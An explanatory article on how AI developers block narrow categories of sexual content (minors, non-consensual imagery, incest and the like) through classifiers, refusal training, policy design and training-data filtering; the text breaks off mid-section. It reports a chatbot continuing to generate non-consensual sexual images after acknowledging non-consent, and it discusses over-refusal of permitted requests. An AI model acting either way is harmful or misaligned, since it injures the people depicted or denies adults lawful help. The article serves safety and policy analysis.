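# Blocking narrow categories of sensitive content in AI models with classifiers and refusal training

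## What it takes to block one kind of content and allow its neighbours

Many of the rules that companies set for their chatbots and image generators cover large, recognisable classes of material, such as instructions for making weapons. It is harder to forbid a small class of content while allowing the larger class around it. In the standard case, a developer may want its model to write erotic fiction for adults, or to talk frankly about sex with a patient, but never to produce sexual content that involves a minor. The small forbidden class is called a narrow category. It shares most of its vocabulary and imagery with the allowed material, and often a single fact separates the two.

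Five such categories come up repeatedly: sexual content involving minors, non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent), incest, bestiality and sexual violence. Companies treat these categories differently. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version fully prohibited only sexual content involving minors and allowed erotica in suitable contexts. Developers layer several safeguards to enforce such a rule.

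### One request, start to finish

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a love scene between two adult characters and attaches a photograph as a reference for the setting.

The service checks the account before it processes the request. The account may hold a birth date, an identity document, a record of past violations, and signals of use from which the service can estimate whether the person is under 18 (age prediction). The service uses this information to decide which set of rules applies. OpenAI's post on teen protections in the Model Spec, for example, describes separate principles for users under 18. If the service makes a mistake here, the later stages can all work perfectly and still apply adult rules to a child. When the chatbot is another company's app running on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may not know the user at all. OpenAI therefore advises developers, in its guide *Build with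 child safety in mind*, to send a "safety identifier", a unique string for each user, so that repeated misuse can be traced to one person.

Next, the service checks what the user sent. It runs the photograph through hash matching, which compares the file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The perceptual hashes that the guide recommends still match after someone resizes or compresses a file, but hash matching misses any image that nobody has catalogued. For new images the service needs a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to belong to a category. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using both methods to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in uploads, with hash lists and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn. Runway, which makes video-generation models, describes the same pairing in *Our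 Approach to Child Safety*.

The words of the request go to a text classifier. Some text classifiers learn from labelled examples. Others are language models that take the written policy as input and reason about whether the request breaks it, so a developer can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI noted in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of the second type, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can perform better, and that the reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power. With either type, the service must refuse the request or pass it on without knowing what the model would have produced.

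The model itself reads the conversation, and refusal training has taught it to decline or redirect certain requests. It produces no separate score, so its decision shows only in the reply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much such training contributes. On prompts that OpenAI designed to elicit many kinds of forbidden images, 22.0% of the images from the standard mode broke policy before any filter acted. The figure was 6.7% in a "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into safe ones. Training can also lead to over-refusal, where the model declines a request that the policy allows, such as the novelist's love scene.

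An output classifier then examines the finished answer before the user receives it, because an innocuous request can yield a forbidden result that the input check could not see. How often the system relies on these checks, rather than on the model producing something safe, varies greatly by category. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, for one of the two models tested, adversarial prompts of all kinds ended in a safe image 77.0% of the time and in a block 21.9% of the time. For sexual prompts, only 10.4% ended in a safe image and 89.1% in a block, so very little of the protection came from the model turning the request into something harmless. The remaining 0.52% of sexual prompts produced violating images that the system would have shown. The previous version's figure was 2.07%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

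Human review is the last stage. At OpenAI, reviewers look at possible abuse only when a classifier has flagged it. When they find CSAM, the company bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. Reviewers can undo a wrong flag, but they see an item that every classifier missed only if somebody complains, which is one reason the developer guide recommends a visible reporting button. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives away the CSAM image classifier it released in November 2026, but only to applicants that have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC.

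### Counting the errors

A classifier returns a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the service blocks an item or sends it to a reviewer. Any threshold produces four outcomes, which the table shows with invented figures for 1,000 items, 100 of them in the forbidden category.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the forbidden category | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
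| Harmless | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that belongs to the category, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of the category that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the 45 false alarms. Although this classifier flags only 5% of harmless items, more than a third of the items it flags are harmless. On real services, forbidden content is usually far rarer than one item in ten, which makes precision lower.

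Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more forbidden items through, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose that, at a higher threshold, the classifier now flags only 60 of the forbidden items and 10 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 86%, but the number of forbidden items that get through doubles, from 20 to 40. The right setting depends partly on what happens to a flagged item. Google's Content Safety API, one of the tools in OpenAI's developer guide, uses its estimate to prioritize items for human review, so a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, whereas a false alarm in a service that blocks automatically denies a user an answer.

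Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that operators need published figures to make this choice well. An average is not enough, because it can hide differences between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main signal in OpenAI's new CSAM classifier flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test.

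Recall can also be measured for a chain of safeguards. In the standard-mode test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, an automated grader judged 685 images to break policy. The prompt check alone would have caught 77.2% of them, the image check alone 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, missing 27 images. If the two checks failed independently, they would have missed about 20, so they tend somewhat to miss the same images. In thinking mode, the combined recall was lower, at 87.5%. Yet the share of all outputs that ended up safe was almost the same, 99.2% compared with 99.1% in standard mode, because the model had produced fewer violating images. The violating images it did produce were presumably harder to spot. A filter's recall therefore means little unless one also knows how often the model produces forbidden material.

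### Why a total ban is easier to enforce

A company that forbids all sexual content needs its system to recognise only that the content is sexual. If the system mistakes a minor for an adult, it still blocks the content, because the rule covers adults too. Once the company allows adult sexual content, the same mistake lets through sexual content involving a minor.

In a hypothetical example, users make 1,000 attempts to obtain sexual content involving minors, and the system recognises 980 of them as sexual. If all sexual content is banned, the system blocks those 980 and 20 get through. If only sexual content involving minors is banned, the system must also recognise that a minor is involved. If it does so in 90% of the 980 cases, it blocks 882 and 118 get through, almost six times as many, even though it recognises sexual content equally well.

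Under a total ban, a developer can set the threshold for "may involve a minor" very low, because any adult scene it wrongly flags would have been blocked anyway. If the developer excludes only a narrow category, the same false alarm means refusing a lawful request from an adult who was entitled to an answer. Complaints about these over-refusals lead developers to raise the threshold, which lowers recall.

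Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line will face "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Fallon McNulty of NCMEC said that companies whose models allow nudity or explicit output need very strong measures to keep out anything related to children, in remarks reported by Tangermann in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report, says that when OpenAI's engineers trained models on sexual material for a since-shelved adult mode, the models also produced depictions of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

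A cautious system enforcing a total ban on sexual content will also refuse some acceptable material in medicine, sex education, art and ordinary romance. Those errors are less serious than letting abuse material through. The ban still blocks abuse material when the system misjudges age, but not when it fails to recognise the material as sexual. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press on child-safety model cards describes systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator to avoid training on real abuse images. These systems can miss material in which the nudity is not explicit or the child's face is not visible. Classifiers trained on real cases detect a broader range of signs.

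### Facts the content may not contain

When a system allows adult content, the decision to block something depends on age, consent, kinship or identity, which the text or image often does not show. A story may omit its characters' ages, or give them only once, many messages before the scene being checked. A picture made without consent can look identical to one made with it. Kinship may be stated only in a caption. The system needs a reference to tell that a generated face belongs to a real person, and it has none for most private individuals.

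A system may fail to act on a fact even when the user states it outright. In an interview excerpt that PBS broadcast, Ashley St. Clair said that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, confirmed that she did not consent to sexual images of her and then kept producing them.

British legislators faced the same problem and based their test on appearances. Section 107 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* concerns explicit, realistic pornographic images in which someone is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The test is what a reasonable person would think from the image and any sound or information that comes with it. A classifier works from much the same evidence, so it can at least approximate that test, but no such test is available for consent.

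The law is firmest on sexual content involving minors. The tenth edition of a global review by ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, found only 10 countries without legislation specifically on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), though another 28 did not criminalise simple possession. Some laws also distinguish between real and virtual images. In the United States, the First Amendment protects purely virtual images, which involve no real child, unless they are obscene, though Lawfare notes that sexually explicit images of children nearly always would be. Britain goes further and is outlawing AI models optimised to make CSAM, along with written instructions for using AI to make it, according to the government's factsheet on the legislation. Company rules tend to ignore such distinctions. OpenAI, for example, forbids CSAM whether or not AI made any part of it, and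 bans users who try to obtain fiction that sexualises minors.

Non-consensual imagery of adults is increasingly a crime too. British law criminalises creating or requesting a purported intimate image of an adult, and the 2026 Act adds an offence of making or supplying "nudification" tools.

The law is patchier for the other three categories. The Act criminalises possessing or publishing pornography that shows sex between relatives, or between people pretending to be relatives, and pornography that shows strangulation or suffocation. It also widens the offence of sexual activity with an animal, but that offence covers the act itself, while older law covers extreme pornographic images. The provisions on relatives and on apparent minors were not in force when the Act received Royal Assent, and both cover only images. The Next Web called the incest and bestiality in OpenAI's experiments illegal,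 but whether written fiction about adults is illegal on those grounds depends heavily on the country. When a chatbot declines to write such a story, the reason is often only its developer's policy.

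## How developers write adult-content policies

A developer that wants to allow adult material but block closely related prohibited content has to define the boundary in writing before training a model or classifier on it. Companies usually divide this definition between a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service, and a behaviour specification, which describes how the company intends its model to respond. The two can differ. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no general ban on adult sexual content, only on narrower categories such as sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises people under 18. The Model Spec, however, has directed the models to decline most erotica. One user started a thread titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No." on OpenAI's community forum to complain about the mismatch.

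### Who can unlock what

Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule. OpenAI can change a system rule for a particular product, but developers and users cannot. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025, the ban on sexual content involving minors was a root rule and the limit on erotica was a system rule. A company building an app on OpenAI's models therefore could not lift that limit by instructing the model to write erotica. It could only describe its setting, such as a sexual-health service, and rely on the exception for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other suitable contexts.

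Other companies set different limits on adult content. The table compares OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024, the 2025 licence terms for Meta's downloadable Llama models, and xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the four older ones may be out of date.

| Company | Adult sexual content by default | What a business customer can change | What nobody may produce | Text, images and video |
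|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No erotica outside suitable contexts | Nothing by instruction; OpenAI can grant partners exceptions to some usage policies | Sexual content involving minors | One erotica rule for text, audio and visuals; extra rules on real people's likenesses |
| Anthropic | No explicit content, including erotic chat | Nothing; the ban covers businesses too | Sexualised minors, including in fiction and role-play | No separate rule for each medium |
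| Google | No content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with educational and artistic exceptions | The sensitivity of the filter for explicit content | Child sexual abuse material | Developers can restrict generated images of people to adults |
| Meta (Llama) | No general ban | Almost everything, since the customer runs the model | Child exploitation and sexual violence | No separate rule for each medium |
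| xAI | No general ban | No unlocking scheme in the policy | Sexualised children; pornographic likenesses of real people | No separate rule for each medium |

All five companies forbid sexual content involving minors, but some can enforce the ban more easily than others. Google can keep its child-safety filter on regardless of a customer's preferences because the model runs on Google's computers. Meta's ban is a licence term for anyone who downloads a Llama model, and they can remove any safeguards that came with it. When a company's written policy is permissive, more also depends on the product team's settings, as happened later with xAI's Grok.

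The use of a real person's likeness is a problem more often with images than with text. In August 2025, OpenAI's rules for its image and video tools let users depict many public figures but prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery. Public figures could ask OpenAI to exclude them. OpenAI's current usage policies also forbid using anyone's photorealistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

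### OpenAI's rules since 2024

OpenAI started with a broad rule. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content" among six basic rules, and said that the people who train its models would use the document as guidelines. The category covered anything out of place in a professional conversation, which, as Brown (2024) reported in the magazine Reason, might include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. This standard is based more on embarrassment than on harm, and it groups love scenes with swear words. OpenAI was already asking whether it could responsibly allow such material in age-appropriate contexts.

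*ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism* describes how the February 2025 version replaced the single class with three tiers. The "prohibited" tier covered sexual content involving minors, and the "restricted" tier below it covered content such as bomb-making instructions and sensitive personal data. The "sensitive" tier covered erotica and gore, which were acceptable in the right context.

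Users got less than the article's headline suggested. In the October 2025 version, one example is a request for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the approved answer is suggestive but not explicit. Asking for fiction evidently does not create an "artistic context" by itself. The rule's only other example is a biological question, so readers cannot tell what kind of creative request would qualify.

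The tiers also differ in what the model may do with text a user supplies. It may translate, summarise or correct a user's own erotic story, on the reasoning that the user already has the material and the model adds little risk. Sexual content involving minors is excluded, and the model may not reproduce it in any form.

The same version still included a note about a possible "grown-up mode", which many users and developers had requested after May 2024. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring the idea while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, one user quoted the note and wished for news about it. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced a plan to allow erotica for verified adults, which the company later shelved.

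In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. The first is to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals when they conflict. Another is to treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults.

OpenAI released its latest rewrite of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the rewrite as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command essentially intact. He found a new note that the model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This could matter when a chatbot writes the prompt for a separate image generator. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious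 answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

A written rule describes how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models may not fully follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Meta's internal guidelines

Public policies are short, but the people who train and test a model work from longer internal documents full of examples. Those examples can permit things that the public policy appears to rule out. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on one such document, Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out in more than 200 pages which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable.

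Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. For images, one suggested way to deflect a request for a sexualised picture of a famous singer was to show her holding an enormous fish.

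Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, and conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation.

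Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved the document. The standards classified answers by how explicit they were, when the more important fact was that the user was a child. An annotator who followed them would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, and a model or classifier trained on that label would have learned the same thing. Better accuracy would not have helped because the error was in the instructions.

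### From a policy to a label

To make a rule usable, a developer has to turn it into a question that an annotator can answer about one piece of content. OpenAI publishes definitions of the labels used by its moderation tool, a free classifier that developers can run on their users' messages. The label "sexual" applies to "content meant to arouse sexual excitement", such as a description of sexual activity, and to the promotion of sexual services, but not to sex education and wellness. "Sexual/minors" applies to "sexual content that includes an individual who is under 18 years old".

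An annotator using these definitions first decides whether the content meets the definition of sexual content. This depends largely on its apparent purpose, since a textbook and an erotic story may describe the same act. The annotator then decides whether anyone in it is under 18. Because the narrow label depends on the broad one, an annotator who mistakes a passage for educational material may never consider age.

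The tool also has no separate labels for incest, bestiality or non-consensual imagery, so an explicit story about siblings can receive the same "sexual" label as one about unrelated adults. A developer that forbids incest stories but allows other explicit fiction needs another classifier or a model that can reason from a written policy. OpenAI's documentation for the tool has listed "sexual/minors" as a label for text only, while "sexual" covers images as well.

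### Cases that strain the definitions

An adult-content policy needs a default for characters whose ages are unclear. The Model Spec's example of a forbidden request involves a high-school freshman and a teacher. It gives no ages, but the school year indicates that the student is a minor. Many stories offer no such clue. If annotators presume that characters are adults, the classifier will learn to pass some material about minors. If they require proof of adulthood, it will learn to block a lot of ordinary adult fiction, which seldom states characters' ages. A chatbot, unlike an annotator, can ask the user how old a character is. The Spec tells the model never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, but a question about a character's age concerns the content of the story.

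When a description presents an adult as youthful, a policy can go by the stated age. This is simple to apply, but it lets a single number outweigh everything else in the description. A policy can instead go by the overall impression, as Britain's new law on pornographic images does, but annotators will then treat some real adults as children because they are small or look young. A compromise is to send conflicting cases to a human reviewer, who still has to make the same judgement.

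OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors applies "whether fictional or real", so it includes drawings of invented characters. Annotators have to decide what age a drawing represents, which is difficult because the character has no real age to check and many drawing styles give adults large eyes and smooth faces. They may also have to weigh the character's appearance against an age given in a caption or in the series the character comes from.

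Serious novels depict child abuse, and students write essays about them. The Spec permits discussion in non-graphic educational contexts, and in its freshman example the model offers to write about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences without sexual detail. However, the model may not translate a graphic passage of abuse from a published novel, however respectable the book is, if the Spec's ban on transforming such content is read literally.

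Sex education and clinical questions are easier, at least when the user is an adult. Under the Spec, a model should answer a plain question about what happens during intercourse, and refusing it as erotic is a violation. If a 14-year-old asks the same question, the usage policies' ban on exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual content also applies, so somebody has to decide how much detail is appropriate at that age. A paediatrician who asks about signs of abuse should also get a factual answer, since an answer can discuss both children and sex without being sexual content.

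The Spec allows people to describe abuse they suffered as children, provided the account is not graphic and the model keeps a factual tone. But a survivor preparing a statement for the police may need to include graphic detail. If they ask the model to correct the grammar, the ban on transforming prohibited material seems to require a refusal, even though the user wrote every word and has an obviously legitimate reason. An exception would help the survivor, but it would require the model to judge whether a claim of personal experience is true.

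Role-play complicates adult-content policies because the user is also a participant. The rules on teenagers' use in OpenAI's current usage policies forbid "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". The phrase could refer to the age of the user or of the character, so a careful annotator would want clarification.

### When annotators disagree

People who label content differ in what they find offensive. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate social media comments. Young adults, people who identified as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. The study suggests that the choice of annotators affects what a classifier learns, but it covered toxicity in general, so it cannot show how much annotators differ over erotica or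 apparent age.

Detailed instructions can reduce the disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen, Hovy and Pierrehumbert (2022) distinguished between asking annotators for their own view and asking them to apply a fixed standard. In their experiment on hate speech, annotators with full guidelines agreed far more often than those who followed their own judgement. A fixed standard therefore suits a company enforcing one policy. However, annotators can also agree on how to apply a bad standard, as Meta's contractors could have done with its rules on romantic chats with children.

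Disagreement is also easy to overlook when a category is rare. Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 items and each marks 20 as belonging to the narrow category, but only 10 of those are the same items. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither marked, so their agreement rate is 98%. But they agree on only a third of the 30 items that at least one of them marked.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who each mark 2% of items as forbidden would agree on about 96% of items by chance (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608). Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who saw only the 98% agreement might think the definition was clear.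 Recall measured against one annotator's labels would also be unreliable, because the other annotator would dispute half of the items labeled forbidden.

### Should developers allow adult content at all?

The argument from autonomy is that adults may lawfully read and write about sex, and a software company has no special right to stop them. OpenAI has accepted much of this in principle. It said it kept its prohibited tier narrow to "maximize freedom for our users", and Altman defended its plan to allow erotica as treating adults like adults.

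Writers have a more practical complaint, which is that a great deal of fiction includes sex and a model that refuses to write about it is a poor collaborator. The same forum thread that contrasted policy and model included an accusation that OpenAI was "sterilizing art" and a request for an age-verified adult mode. Over-blocking can also harm people outside fiction, since someone with an embarrassing medical question may not ask again after a refusal. It is unclear how often that happens, and forum complaints come from the most annoyed users.

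Harm reduction is another argument for allowing some adult content. The forum post *OpenAI's NSFW policy* points out that people were already having sexual conversations with ChatGPT and ignoring the warnings. The post favours a commercial adult model with limits, because with unlimited models it is "easy to overstep your own boundaries and get hurt". On this view, a ban does not end the demand, and some users will turn to less careful services.

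Opponents worry first that a chatbot offering sexual or romantic attention at any hour could encourage people to rely on it in place of other people. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 participants in 2025, and those who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, and the trial did not isolate sexual conversation, so the evidence justifies caution but does not show that erotica causes loneliness or dependence. Better filters cannot resolve this objection, because it applies to lawful content reaching the adults it was meant for.

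Almost everyone on both sides wants to prevent minors from being exposed to adult content, which sets this objection apart from the others. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents on media, argued in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Supporters of adult content usually propose age checks. Whether these are good enough depends on how many children they mistake for adults, and even a small error rate can affect many children on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

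The last objection, which also worries Fallon McNulty of NCMEC, is that a model allowed to produce erotica may also produce content in forbidden categories. A company can forbid incest or bestiality in one line of policy while permitting other erotica, but the trouble OpenAI's engineers reportedly had with the shelved adult mode suggests that a trained model may not separate them as reliably.

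## What training data and refusal training can and cannot remove

A model's abilities come mostly from its training data, the text or images it first learns from. Later training shapes how it uses those abilities to respond to requests. A developer can try to block a narrow category of content at either stage. If cleaning the data left a model unable to depict something, the model would not need to be trained to refuse. But very large datasets are hard to clean completely, and a model can produce things that none of its training examples showed.

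### Cleaning a dataset of billions

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. The non-profit LAION published it for research, and developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. LAION had filtered the list for illegal material, but Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of known abuse images among the links. He matched hashes to find catalogued files, then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed abuse content. They reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

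Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images, of which outside bodies had validated about 1,000. 404 Media reported that public chat messages showed LAION's leaders knew before the discovery that their datasets might contain such material.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) had compared its list with about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, and with hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. LAION called the figure a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only material that its partners already knew about, so uncatalogued images could have remained. Altered copies could also have remained, because LAION compared exact hashes rather than perceptual ones. LAION concluded that current filters alone were not reliable enough to protect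 a dataset of this size.

Cleaning the list did not change models already trained with it. The Stanford report recommended that companies stop distributing such models where feasible, and PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face. People who had downloaded the model still had their copies. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, describes retraining from scratch as the gold standard for repairing a finished model, but prohibitively expensive. Cheaper methods try to erase a concept from the existing model, but they give only probabilistic guarantees and remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

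Developers now commonly filter their training data, but their public descriptions of the filtering are short. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company uses its moderation tool and other safety classifiers to help keep out explicit material, including sexual content involving a minor. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a general filter for "not safe for work" content and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Neither document gives a recall figure for its filtering. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warns that filters for adult content can miss signals specific to child abuse material, and recommends dedicated detectors and expert review. But *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists reliable detection in training data among the unresolved technical problems.

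### How permitted concepts combine

Even if a developer removed every abuse image from the training data, an image generator could still learn what children look like from family photographs and what sexual activity looks like from adult pornography. Generators routinely combine things they have learned separately, which is how one can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen such a picture. Researchers call this ability composition, or concept fusion, and it is a large part of why these models are useful.

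Fortune reported that before the LAION investigation, anti-abuse researchers thought AI tools produced abuse imagery only by combining concepts. The discovery of real abuse images in the training data added another route but did not show which mattered more. The Stanford report, quoted in The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*, cautioned that these images did not necessarily have a drastic effect on outputs beyond the models' ability to combine concepts.

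Only a few authorised bodies can test this directly, because generating the material is otherwise illegal. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins. For *Position* (2026), Kale, Portnoff and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none of blonde people wearing glasses. The models could still generate blonde people in glasses, provided they had seen enough examples of each trait.

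This is why some child-safety groups ask for more than the removal of illegal images. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) asks developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" to keep images of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content. A later Thorn checklist applies this separation to images, video and audio. Thorn (2024) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and several other companies committed to the broader Safety by Design principles in April 2024. In an update eighteen months later, which relied partly on the companies' self-reported data, Thorn still thought that more companies needed measures against composition.

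The request to keep pornography and images of children out of the same training set is easiest to meet for a company that wants no adult content, because it can remove the pornography and keep the images of children. A company that wants its image generator to produce adult material has to remove the images of children instead, which also removes many images of ordinary life. Some images are also hard to classify. Kale and colleagues give the example of children's medical images, which a nudity filter may well remove even though a medical model needs them.

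The subjects of children and sex can hardly be separated in text training data. A general-purpose language model needs information about both to discuss puberty, summarise a court judgment or help a doctor. Ordinary writing also contains the parts of a forbidden story.

### What partial cleaning achieves

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children in image datasets. They chose to filter out images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their best detector, which used both the image and its caption, found 93.9% of the images of children. It also wrongly flagged 35.0% of the images without children, and only about a third of the images it flagged contained a child.

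They then used that detector on a dataset of about 2.3 million images. It removed 27.2% of the images but left an estimated 9,800 images of children. At the same recall, filtering a dataset of billions of images would leave millions of images of children.

To test how much the remaining images mattered, Creţu and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. People then judged whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses, which stood in for sexual content. The children in the resulting images looked at least six years older, and filtering made the task harder, but a determined user needed only a few more attempts.

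A large drop in a model's success rate can give little protection, because users can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If filtering cuts *r* from 50% to 20%, a user needs 11 attempts instead of 4 for a 90% chance of success. On a company's own service, the extra attempts give classifiers and reviewers more opportunities to notice the user. Someone running a downloaded model faces no such checks and can also train the model further. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering gave no protection to models whose weights (the numbers that define the model) are public.

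In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment to measure how the share of unsafe images in the training data affects output. They trained the same image generator repeatedly, changing only the dataset, and gave each version 10,000 prompts. Nine thousand of the prompts were adversarial and covered nine kinds of unsafe content, from sexual material to weapons. With no flagged images in the training data, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. That rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were.

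The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, the model produced unsafe outputs 20.6% of the time when the dataset had nearly 8 million images and 26.2% of the time when it had 1 million. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images from every version were unsafe, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have noticed no difference.

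The 16.6% rate that remained with no flagged images in the training data is more troubling. To check whether their labelling had been too lax, Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. In a separate run, replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained for safety brought it to 9.6%. The researchers attribute much of the remainder to the generator itself, including its capacity to combine what it has learned. These percentages come from automated judges and cover many harms, so they are not estimates for sexual content involving minors. Even so, a better data filter alone probably would not bring the rate near zero.

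The two studies seem to differ on whether filtering harms a model's other outputs. Friedrich and colleagues measured no loss of image quality, while Creţu and colleagues found that their filtered models were worse at drawing playgrounds and drew women and mothers differently. This is probably because of what each team removed. Friedrich's team removed the 1.2% of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe, whereas Creţu's team removed mostly harmless images, more than a quarter of a dataset, to get rid of a very common concept.

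Filtering has a better record with text when the aim is to remove specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced language models that lacked that knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. The same approach did not durably prevent toxic language or attempts to comply with harmful requests. Some models trained on cleaner data were easier to attack after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) still argues for filtering over later safeguards, which it describes as too weak, but it deals with dangerous capabilities. Writing a forbidden sexual story requires no specialised knowledge, so it belongs with the cases where filtering has worked less well.

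### How developers teach a model to refuse

Since the ability usually survives, developers train the model not to use it. In the oldest method, people or another model write example requests with approved replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce those replies. A request for sexual content about a schoolchild might be paired with a short refusal, and a request for a love scene between adults with the scene itself. Each example shows the model what to write in one situation but not why, so the model may learn to respond to the school, the tone or a particular word when the developer meant the character's age.

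A different training signal comes from comparisons, in which an annotator sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The chatbot then generates replies, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

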